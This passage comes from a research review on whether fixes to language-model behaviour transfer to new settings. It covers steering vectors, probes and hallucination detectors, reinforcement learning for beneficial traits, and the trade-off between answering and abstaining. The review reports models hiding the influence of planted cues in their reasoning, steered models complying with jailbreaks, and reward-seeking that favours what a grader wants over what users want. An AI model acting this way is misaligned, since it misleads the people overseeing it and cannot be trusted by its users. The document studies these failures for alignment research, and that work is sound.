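5. When the model answers a new prompt, the program adds a multiple of this vector to the activations *h* at a chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Both sets of answers are to the same questions, so the subtraction should cancel the subject matter and leave the difference in style, along with any other systematic difference. If the formal answers are longer, the vector will also push the model towards long answers, which may be harmless in conversation but will spoil a summary.

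The effect of steering depends on the strength α as well as the direction. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. As α rose, the behaviour typically grew stronger and then faded, while the text became steadily less coherent. Subbiah and colleagues therefore tuned each vector's layer and strength on five questions, looking for the strongest style that kept coherence at 75 or more out of 100. They did not retune the vectors for other tasks, so a strength chosen on short questions also had to work for summaries and emails.

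### Steering models to disclose a hint

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried to improve reasoning faithfulness in three open models. They gave the models multiple-choice questions from MMLU (academic and professional subjects), BBH (reasoning problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science), with a cue pointing to a wrong option. The cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a hint about how to satisfy the grader, or an insider's unethical tip. Another language model then judged whether the written reasoning mentioned the cue.

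Their main measure subtracts losses from gains:

$$\Delta_{\text{ack}} = \frac{\text{responses that start mentioning the cue} - \text{responses that stop}}{\text{all responses}}$$

Subtracting the responses that stopped mentioning the cue greatly reduces the measured benefit of steering. When the largest model, Gemma-3 12B, was steered on GPQA, about 21% of responses started mentioning the cue and 14% stopped, for a net gain of 7 percentage points. Before steering, 53% of responses had not mentioned the cue, so a researcher who looked only at those could report that steering had repaired about 40% of them.

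Nguyen and colleagues distinguish two easily confused questions: whether steering works at all in a setting, even with a vector built there, and whether a vector built elsewhere works as well as one built in that setting.

Steering often did not work at all. With the professor's opinion as the cue, Gemma-3 12B mentioned it 26 points more often on MMLU, 10 points more often on BBH and 6 points more often on GPQA. Gemma-3 4B hardly changed on any of the three, and Qwen-3.5 9B changed slightly only on GPQA. The table gives the results for all four cues on GPQA, in percentage points, with each vector built and tested on the same cue:

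| | Professor's opinion | Metadata | Grader hint | Insider's tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | +2 | −7 | +2 | −1 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | +5 | −2 | +6 | −4 |
| Gemma-3 12B | +6 | +4 | +1 | +18 |

Each figure comes from only about 140 questions, and only the 18-point gain is clearly too large to be chance. That gain accounts for more than half of Gemma-3 12B's average gain on GPQA.

Where steering worked, the vector's source made little difference. In Gemma-3 12B, vectors built on another cue or dataset did about as well as those built on the one being tested. Across all three models, a transferred vector's effect correlated strongly with that of a vector built in the test setting (0.87 across cues and 0.97 across datasets), but only weakly with its own effect in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22). As was often true of the X-ray models, results in the original setting were a poor guide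 to results in a new one.

These high correlations are partly an artefact of measuring both effects on the same questions against the same unsteered responses. When the researchers measured each effect on a separate half of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 across cues and 0.75 across datasets. They attribute the rest of the shortfall to the small samples. The evidence for transfer is therefore stronger for new datasets than for new cues.

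How the vector was built also mattered little. One method compared the model's real responses, another used ready-made sentences, and two searched for a vector that made a chosen sentence more likely. In one of those two, the sentence was a general resolution to consider the hints in the problem, without naming any cue. On MMLU, all four methods raised Gemma-3 12B's rate of mentioning the professor by 24 to 28 points, so the vectors are unlikely to have stood for something as narrow as "talk about professors".

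Using more varied examples did not make steering work where it had failed. A vector built from all four cues raised mentions on GPQA by 8 points in Gemma-3 12B, compared with an average of 7 for vectors built from single cues, but lowered them by 2 points in both smaller models. A better choice of layer might help, since the method for choosing layers was weak and picked a different one for almost every setting. Some of the apparent differences between datasets may therefore come from differences between layers.

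### Why mentioning a hint is not full faithfulness

A model can mention a hint and still give unfaithful reasoning. It might write "The professor favours B, but I'll work it out myself" and then produce algebra that reaches B only because the professor favoured it. It might also mention a hint that had no effect on its answer. A model that discloses a planted cue may still omit other influences on its answer, such as a bias that nobody planted.

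Nguyen and colleagues address part of this problem by measuring *hidden cue use*: among responses that choose the cued option, the share that do not mention the cue. The figures below are for Gemma-3 12B, before and after steering:

| | Chose the cued option | Mentioned the cue | Hidden cue use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, professor's opinion | 32% → 35% | 62% → 89% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA, all four cues | 71% → 70% | 47% → 54% | 48% → 42% |

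Steering hardly increased how often the model followed the cue, as it would have done if it had raised the number of mentions just by drawing the model's attention to the cue. On MMLU, nearly every response that chose the cued option mentioned the cue after steering, which helps anyone monitoring the model.

But the overall gain on MMLU overstates this improvement. The table's figures imply that only about 11 of the 27 additional mentions per 100 responses came from responses that gave the cued option. The other 16 came from responses that gave a different answer, so there may have been no influence from the cue to disclose.

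The measure also assumes that a model followed the cue whenever it chose the cued option. This is usually reasonable, because the cued option accounted for 76 to 87% of all errors, far more than if the models had picked wrong options at random. However, nobody checked the judge's verdicts against human ones. Steering also made looping or incoherent responses 2 to 3 points more common on average, and it lowered Gemma-3 12B's accuracy on MMLU by 7 points.

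### Writing styles in summaries and emails

Subbiah and colleagues were more pessimistic about transfer. They built their vectors from answers to short questions in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then used them on 125 summaries and 100 emails. Many styles weakened, especially in summaries. In both models, writing with headers and in the second person transferred poorly, while the style of a tweet became much stronger.

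This experiment does not show whether the vectors failed to transfer or the new tasks were hard to steer with any vector. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to build vectors from summaries and test them on summaries. If those vectors had done no better, the original vectors' origin would not have been the problem. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that adding a strong style to a summary may be unnatural for these models, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the test setting mattered far more than the setting a vector came from. If the new tasks were the problem here, adding summaries to the examples used to build the vectors would not have helped much.

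GPT-4.1-mini scored each style from 0 to 100 on short questions, while GPT-4o scored it from −2 to 2 on summaries and emails. Some styles may have appeared to weaken because GPT-4o was a stricter judge. The tweet style was also among the ten weakest on short questions, so its score had more room to rise than to fall.

Combining vectors weakened the styles even when the task and judge stayed the same. With two vectors at once, average style strength fell by between 16 and 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method. With orthogonal vectors, it still fell by 29 points in Qwen and 16 in Llama, and both models' text became incoherent by the researchers' standard. On summaries and emails, four vectors together usually produced little or none of the requested styles. This is a problem for developers who correct faults one at a time, because they will eventually want the corrections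 to work together.

Prompting can succeed where steering fails on the same model. When Bas and Novak asked Llama 3.1 8B to imitate public figures such as Marie Curie, a plain instruction scored 89.1 out of 100 and steering scored 51.4. On personality traits the two were about equal, at 87.9 and 90.8. Bas and Novak suggest that steering is poor at injecting knowledge. But the model evidently had the knowledge, since it used it when prompted, so the low steering score seems to reflect a brittle method rather than missing information.

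### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined whether the activations used to build steering vectors could predict which vectors would be unreliable. The tests used Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions.

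If the difference between paired examples points east for half the pairs and north for the other half, the average difference points north-east. The cosine between this average and each original direction is only 0.71, so on every question much of the push is at right angles to the intended direction. If the two halves point in opposite directions, they cancel out and the averaged vector does almost nothing.

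Braun then built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent many behaviours. If so, using more varied examples will only give a more precise average of several different directions, and the remedy is a method that adjusts the steering to each prompt.

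Steering also worked better in Braun's tests when the positive and negative activations were well separated along the vector. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between separation and steering success across their 50 behaviours. The two results may be compatible, because the studies seem to have measured separation differently. Bas and Novak used the size of the average difference, while Braun also took account of how much the examples overlap. An average difference of 2 between groups whose examples vary by only 0.5 is a stronger signal than a difference of 10 between groups whose examples vary by 20. The studies also measured steering success differently, since Braun scored two-choice answers and Bas and Novak scored free text.

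Bas and Novak did find that more data helped. For a "vegan" persona, vectors built from more examples allowed stronger steering before text quality collapsed. More examples reduce the random error in an average, which is a different benefit from variety.

### Side effects that appear only in new settings

A fix can also transfer well but become harmful in its new setting. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five steering methods on models with up to eight billion parameters. In one experiment, they steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The fix succeeded by the usual tests, since it also worked on new kinds of harmless request and the models largely kept refusing harmful ones.

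Then the researchers placed a jailbreak, a text designed to get around a model's refusals, before each harmful request. The steered models complied significantly more often than the originals. This happened even when the researchers had built the vectors to preserve refusals, for instance by making them orthogonal to the direction for refusing harmful requests. Those vectors had preserved refusals of plainly worded requests.

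In their other experiment, on source faithfulness, they steered models to follow a supplied passage that contradicted what the models had learned in training. The models followed such passages more often, and their answers without a passage stayed accurate. But they also became more likely to draw on irrelevant or misleading passages.

More varied examples could plausibly help here if they include passages the model should not follow. If the model should follow every passage, "follow the passage" and "follow the passage if it bears on the question" produce the same answers, so the data don't favour the better rule. Li and colleagues trained models on matched prompts, in which a rule sometimes applied and sometimes didn't, and this improved the models on both kinds of question. Adding passages on new subjects would not have the same effect if the model should follow all of them.

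### Detectors that track consistency instead of truth

Some developers try to detect a model's faults without changing the model. A common tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. Nguyen and colleagues trained probes to recognise responses that mentioned the cue. They scored each probe on how well it ranked these responses above the others, where 0.5 is chance. The scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.98 on MMLU but only from 0.61 to 0.70 on GPQA.

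Training the probes on pooled data from several cues or datasets gave them more examples and more variety, but their scores were even lower, at about 0.57 to 0.60. This is weak evidence that variety does not help, because the probes had more parameters than training examples. They classified their training data perfectly, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. Across the four cues on GPQA, higher probe scores also did not correspond to more effective steering vectors.

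A detector for factual errors can perform well by recognising whether an answer is consistent rather than whether it is correct. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found that existing detection techniques work this way. They studied *prompt multiplicity*, which occurs when different versions of a prompt for the same question lead a model to different answers, and found over 50% inconsistency on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a test of medical hallucinations.

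Such a detector may fail on a new kind of question even if the model is just as accurate there. Take an invented model that answers 100 questions about obscure facts and 100 about popular misconceptions:

| | Obscure facts | Popular misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and stable when reworded | 60 | 60 |
| Right, but changes when reworded | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong, and changes when reworded | 25 | 5 |
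| Wrong, but stable when reworded | 5 | 25 |

The model answers 70% of questions correctly on both sets, one about obscure facts and the other about misconceptions. A detector that flags unstable answers catches 25 of the 30 errors about obscure facts, but only 5 of the 30 about misconceptions. A developer who tested the detector only on obscure facts would wrongly conclude that it detects false answers in general.

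Training the detector on both sets would help only if something in the model distinguishes stable falsehoods from stable truths. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models often contain no such distinction. If they are right, the detector needs information from outside the model, such as a reference work, however varied its training data is.

Retrieval can supply such information, but Ganesh and colleagues found that it can also introduce new inconsistencies, perhaps because a reworded question brings up different documents. Inconsistency also complicates tests of transfer, because a fix may seem to fail on a new prompt when the rewording alone would have changed the model's answer. A fair test needs several wordings of each question, with and without the fix.

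### Training that reaches new domains and agent tasks

The most encouraging evidence on transfer comes from reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations that pressure a model to behave badly and test traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The conversations cover health, education, science, law, engineering and other fields. The OpenAI researchers mixed a small amount of this material into an otherwise standard training run, then compared the model with one trained without it using the same amount of computation.

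The model trained on these conversations did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, which covered deception, sycophancy, reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) and harmful behaviour by agents (models that carry out tasks instead of just answering questions). If the training had made no difference, we would expect the model to do better on about half. The benchmarks overlap in what they measure, so they are not 53 independent tests, and the count does not show how large the gains were. Safety training on conversations can therefore improve behaviour on agent tasks, although it may not do so for every model or every kind of harm.

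The training conversations did not need to cover many subjects. The model still improved on health benchmarks when Jagadeesh and colleagues removed all health and science conversations from the training data. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on unrelated tests of deception and reward hacking. Harmful behaviour can spread from narrow training too. Earlier researchers had found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated situations.

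The improved model also resisted prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice. The model with beneficial training deteriorated less than the comparison model, especially outside medicine. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might explain some of the difference.

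OpenAI did not release its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to repeat the experiment with their own. They reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but got much weaker effects on other open models. They suggest that their data may not have been good enough to improve those models, or that newer models have less room for improvement. The effects of steering can also vary this much between models.

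### How varied training can favour the wrong strategy

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tends to accompany a high reward, including traits that play no part in the scoring. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested whether the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, describes this process. In its simplest form,

$$\text{change in a trait's frequency} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{reward},\, \text{trait})}{\text{average reward}}$$

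Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and these receive an average reward of 0.6 while the others receive 0.4, perhaps because the model tends to sound confident when it is right. The covariance between confidence and reward is 0.05, and the average reward is 0.5. If training scales each answer's probability in proportion to its reward, the share of confident answers rises by 0.05/0.5, or 10 points, to 60%, even though nobody rewarded confidence itself. The equation closely matched the course of training in the paper's simulations. A trait that never appeared in any answer could not spread, however useful it might have been.

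Varied training can help by giving a good behaviour more chances to appear and be rewarded. It also favours strategies that work across many tasks. If 10,000 training steps are spread evenly over 100 tasks, a trick that works on only one task can be rewarded in about 100 steps, while a strategy that works on every task can be rewarded in all 10,000. The general strategy can therefore become more common than the tricks, even if it started out much rarer.

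A language model can do well across training environments by doing honest, careful work, or by figuring out what the grader wants and supplying it, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. *Physics of RL* studies reward-seeking in a small mathematical model. In this model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate, but enough variety can always make up for its rarity. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when rarity and variety are plotted on logarithmic scales. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, uses a more general framework for measuring why traits spread. It similarly predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments,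 including reward-seeking.

How varied training affects a behaviour fix therefore depends on the reward. Training across medicine, law and programming should favour true answers if the graders can tell them from plausible inventions, but it should favour plausible inventions just as strongly if all three graders accept them. In that case, adding a fourth subject whose grader has the same weakness would make the problem worse.

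Evidence from real models has so far been mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught them that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The models and their training differ in too many ways to tell whether variety explains the different results.

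## Comparisons of how released models trade answers against errors

Comparisons of finished models show which combinations of right and wrong answers real systems reach, but not why one model does better than another, as the o3 and Olmo results illustrate. A combination that no model has reached may still be possible.

Researchers also can't easily tell how many correct answers a cautious model loses by declining questions. For example, if a model answers 45 of 100 questions correctly, answers 5 incorrectly and declines the other 50, it might have answered most of those 50 correctly, or none of them. Researchers could find out by making it answer every question, but they can't tell from the three totals alone.

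### Bold models and cautious ones

In May 2026, Yona and colleagues used a comparison of this kind to argue that models lose many correct answers by being cautious. They focused on models answering obscure questions from memory, such as which American television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. They plotted published results from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. No model came close to answering everything correctly. Most leading models answered nearly every question and made many errors, while the cautious ones made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers.

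Yona and colleagues take that empty region as a sign that models cannot tell their errors from their knowledge, but it may be empty because no model knew enough of the answers to reach it, however well it recognised its errors. A model that knows half the answers and judges its own knowledge perfectly would get 50% right and none wrong, which is still far from answering everything correctly. The cautious models may also know less than the bold ones, in which case caution does not explain the gap between them.

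### What abstention costs at each level of discrimination

Direct measurements of discrimination are better evidence. The usual measure is AUROC, which researchers also used for the X-ray models. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer from a model has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. One study found an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, and another found only 0.68 to 0.72 when GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies.

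To show what such figures mean in practice, they simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew the confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect, so that any loss of right answers would come from poor discrimination. With an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers. At 0.85 the loss would be about 28%, and it would fall below 5% only at about 0.95 or higher, far above the AUROC of any method they found for questions of this kind.

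Their appendix counts errors as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. For 1,000 questions, the figures work out as follows. The second row, for withholding answers at random, is added for comparison:

| | Right answers given | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers given | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 750 | 0 | 250 | 25% |
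| AUROC 0.50 (random) | 150 | 600 | 50 | 25% |
| AUROC 0.71 | 360 | 390 | 50 | 12% |
| AUROC 0.85 | 540 | 210 | 50 | 8% |
| AUROC 0.95 | over 712 | under 38 | 50 | under 7% |

The "5%" target is therefore more lenient than it sounds. With an AUROC of 0.71, a user sees 410 answers, and about one in eight is wrong. Cutting that to one in twenty would require a stricter threshold, and with the distributions in the appendix, the model could then answer only about 21 of the 1,000 questions, 20 of them correctly.

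Two scores with the same AUROC can also differ in how many right answers they must withhold to reach a given number of errors. Suppose a model gives 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones. One score identifies half of the wrong answers with certainty and ranks everything else at random, while another identifies half of the right answers with certainty and ranks the rest at random. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. To get down to 50 wrong answers, the first has to withhold 450 right ones and the second only 300. The second can even remove every error and keep 375 right answers, which the first cannot do. Yona and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish the whole trade-off curve instead of a single number.

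### Is the information missing, or only hard to extract?

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may lack the information to separate truths from errors. They cite three findings that fit this conjecture: classifiers trained to detect truth in a model's activations transfer poorly to new data, models give some false answers with high confidence, and training models to confess their own violations has not carried over to hallucinations. However, they later call the loss of correct answers through abstention "unavoidable", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

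Some errors may be impossible in principle for a model to distinguish from correct answers. Suppose two obscure people each appear in one training document, and one of the documents gives the wrong birthday. If both documents look equally trustworthy, a model that relies on them has no basis for treating one date as more reliable than the other, and no method of reading its activations could find one.

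Many errors are guesses, such as a date given for a birthday that never appeared in the training text. A program that kept an index of that text could recognise that the birthday was missing and decline to answer. A language model instead compresses the text into a fixed set of weights and loses much of the record of what the text did and didn't contain. This is a limit of current models, and a different design might ease it.

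These measurements do not establish how much information remains after the compression. Each AUROC measures one method of extracting a confidence score from one model, so it gives only a lower limit on the information the model contains. Several of the figures also come from older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. Yona and colleagues discuss the objection that better methods might extract more information, but doubt that models have a signal of truth that works for every obscure fact. Developers would benefit from a much less complete signal. Raising the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 would let the model give 180 of the 390 right answers withheld in the table.

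They also cite growing evidence that base models have well-calibrated confidence and that later training makes the calibration worse. The worse calibration matters for abstention only if later training also makes confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, either by changing how the scores rank the answers or by giving right and wrong answers the same score.

### Models of late 2026, without search

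Newer figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities, run by a company that compares AI models. It reports three numbers:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it gets wrong, as opposed to declining or answering in part.
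- The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. A model with 50 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 abstentions has a rate of 20%. A model with 85 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 5 abstentions has a rate of 67%, although it makes the same number of errors and answers far more questions correctly.

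When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. The table shows how the balance has changed since then, in percentages of all questions. The share of wrong answers follows from the published accuracy and either the net score or the hallucination rate, so it may be off by about a point:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or answered in part |
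|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, original test | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5, original test | 65 | 22 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, original test | 67 | 24 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, version 1.1 | 79 | 12 | 9 |

Not every new release improved the balance between right answers and errors. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was more likely than Fable 5 to answer when it lacked the knowledge to do so. Its right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 points, so the net score stayed level. The new version seems to trade more errors for more right answers. The Decoder similarly links the 50% hallucination rate of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, to its tendency to answer more often when uncertain.

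Fable 5.2 left about as many questions unanswered as Fable 5.1 but gave half as many wrong answers. An easier test is unlikely to be the reason, since version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it. Better abstention can't be the main reason either, because Fable 5.1 failed to give a full answer to only 9% of questions, and answering all of those correctly would have raised its accuracy to only 76%. Fable 5.2 must have got more of the facts right, which fits Yona and colleagues' view that most progress on factual questions comes from greater knowledge rather than better recognition of its limits.

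These results may come from more than one model, because Fable 5.2 runs with a fallback model that answers some questions in its place. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5 had fallen back to Claude Opus 4.8 on 9% of this test.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second only to Fable 5.2 in accuracy and reports a hallucination rate of 59%, about the same as the 57% implied by Fable 5.2's figures. Three settings of Fable 5.2 top the accuracy ranking, the lowest at 77%, so GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy can be no higher than that and it must get at least 13% of questions wrong.

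Google's Gemini 4 models are cautious. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates in the ranking, each answering 4% of questions wrongly. But a low rate doesn't prove that a model can distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. LFM3-1.7B, which ranks third at 8%, is a tiny model that probably declines most of the questions.

The significance of Carbon's 4% depends on its accuracy. The rankings name only the top three models on each measure, but Carbon's accuracy can be no more than about 66%, because a higher figure would have put its net score in the top three. If its accuracy were 60%, Carbon would give 600 right answers and 16 wrong ones per 1,000 questions, better on both counts than the simulated model with an AUROC of 0.85. That would be strong evidence that the discrimination gap Yona and colleagues describe is closing. If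 its accuracy were 20%, Carbon would give 200 right answers and 32 wrong ones, and even the simulated score with an AUROC of 0.71 could do better.

Models have come much closer to combining high accuracy with few errors, but none matches both Fable 5.2's accuracy and Carbon's low error rate. A model that did would get 79% of questions right and about 1% wrong, for a net score of 78, compared with 67 for Fable 5.2, the best so far.

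### Longer reasoning

Several studies of earlier models found that reasoning at length before answering made them hallucinate more and abstain less. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) describes two such studies. The first used AbstentionBench, a set of 20 datasets, to compare two reasoning models with counterparts that had no reasoning training. The training weakened abstention by 24% on average, even in subjects it had covered. In the second, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on school mathematics made models more likely to call tools they did not have, although the mathematics problems involved no tools.

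Ravikumar blames rewards that give no credit for declining to answer. This is probably part of the explanation, but Yin and colleagues saw the same effect when they switched reasoning on with a prompt, without further training. Yona and colleagues add that reasoning models are better at expressing their confidence, even though they hallucinate more. Reasoning may therefore give a model better information for deciding when to abstain while making it less likely to do so.

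The latest models do not show a consistent effect. Many of them have effort settings that control how long they reason. In Fable 5.2, going from high effort to the maximum raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, while wrong answers stayed at 12 or 13%. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, scored a net 44 at high effort and 43 at the next setting up. Differences this small may be due to chance, since Artificial Analysis asks a model each of the test's 3,000 questions only once.

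Gemini 4 Carbon may be an exception. Its 4% rate came from medium effort, and its rate at the highest setting is not among the three lowest. If the ranking covers that setting, the rate there was about 8% or more, roughly double its medium-effort rate. But Argon reached 4% at high effort, so reasoning at length does not necessarily make a model guess.

These figures all show the effect of changing how long a finished reasoning model thinks, on questions that all have answers. AbstentionBench instead compares models with and without reasoning training, and it also includes questions that nobody could answer. On those questions, a model that reasons for longer has more chances to invent the missing detail.

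### Stating uncertainty in words

Yona and colleagues propose a third option besides answering and abstaining, which is to give the answer and say how sure the model is. They call the goal *faithful uncertainty*, where "faithful" refers to the model's own confidence instead of a source document. They measure that confidence by asking the same question many times:

$$\text{confidence in an answer} = 1 - \text{share of repeated answers that contradict it}$$

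An answer is more faithful the closer the model's confidence is to the answer's *decisiveness*, the probability that a reader would give it judging only by its wording. Suppose a model says that somebody was born in 1961, and three of ten repeated answers give another year, so its confidence is 0.7. If it states the date flatly and a reader takes that as 95% certain, the gap is 0.25. "Probably 1961, but I'm not certain" might bring the gap close to zero.

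A model that is usually confident could get a good average by always sounding certain, so the researchers give every level of confidence equal weight. A score of 0.5 means the model's wording is unrelated to its confidence. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

For the simulated model with an AUROC of 0.71, this approach would state the 410 answers above the threshold plainly and present the other 590 as guesses. The user would get the 390 right answers that abstention would have withheld, along with 200 wrong ones, all marked as uncertain. The 50 confident errors would remain. Hedging relies on the same score as abstention, so it reduces the harm from poor discrimination but doesn't make the discrimination better. Yona and colleagues accept that only more knowledge can remove errors made with real confidence.

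The argument counts only confident errors as hallucinations. This definition is reasonable, because a guess labelled as a guess is not presented as fact. But one can object that it changes the goal instead of reaching it, since a hedged false answer is still false and factuality has not improved. The claim that the trade-off "dissolves" also goes too far, because the user now has 590 guesses, two thirds of them right, and must decide which to act on. Hedged guesses are better than no answer for a pub quiz, but they may be worse for a drug dose, especially if the user ignores the hedge.

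A related complaint is that users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues suggest in reply that a model mark only the doubtful part, such as one date or one line of code. They also reject hedging everything, because users then could not tell which answers to trust.

They argue that faithful uncertainty is feasible in principle because a model's stated confidence has to match only its internal state, not the facts. A faithful model can therefore still be wrong. If it repeats a popular misconception every time it is asked, its confidence is 1, so stating the misconception firmly is perfectly faithful.

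Training a model to express uncertainty is also difficult. Example answers are fixed, but the model's knowledge changes during training, so an "I'm not sure" example may teach it to express doubt about something it has since learned. The model might also learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, regardless of its confidence. It could then pass a test on obscure people but fail on common misconceptions, which involve familiar names.

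### Models with search

Everything so far concerns models working from memory. Search can supply the missing fact, and it narrows the differences between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores for three models of 2025, in per cent:

| | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
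| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 |

The gap between the best and worst model fell from 46 points to 11. The two columns come from separate tests, so the differences between them do not measure the effect of search exactly. The Minecraft test is better evidence that search can shift the curve, because it kept the questions the same and one round of search raised both correct abstentions and attempted answers on average.

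A low error rate with search may be weak evidence of the model's own judgement. Yona and colleagues point out that it may reflect good search results, and that the model's weakness appears when the search fails or returns something unexpected. A model also has to decide when to search and whether to believe what it finds. If it is too sure of its memory, it skips a search it needed or dismisses a correct page. If it can't tell what it knows, it looks up everything, as current search agents tend to do, or gives up a correct answer because a web page contradicts it.
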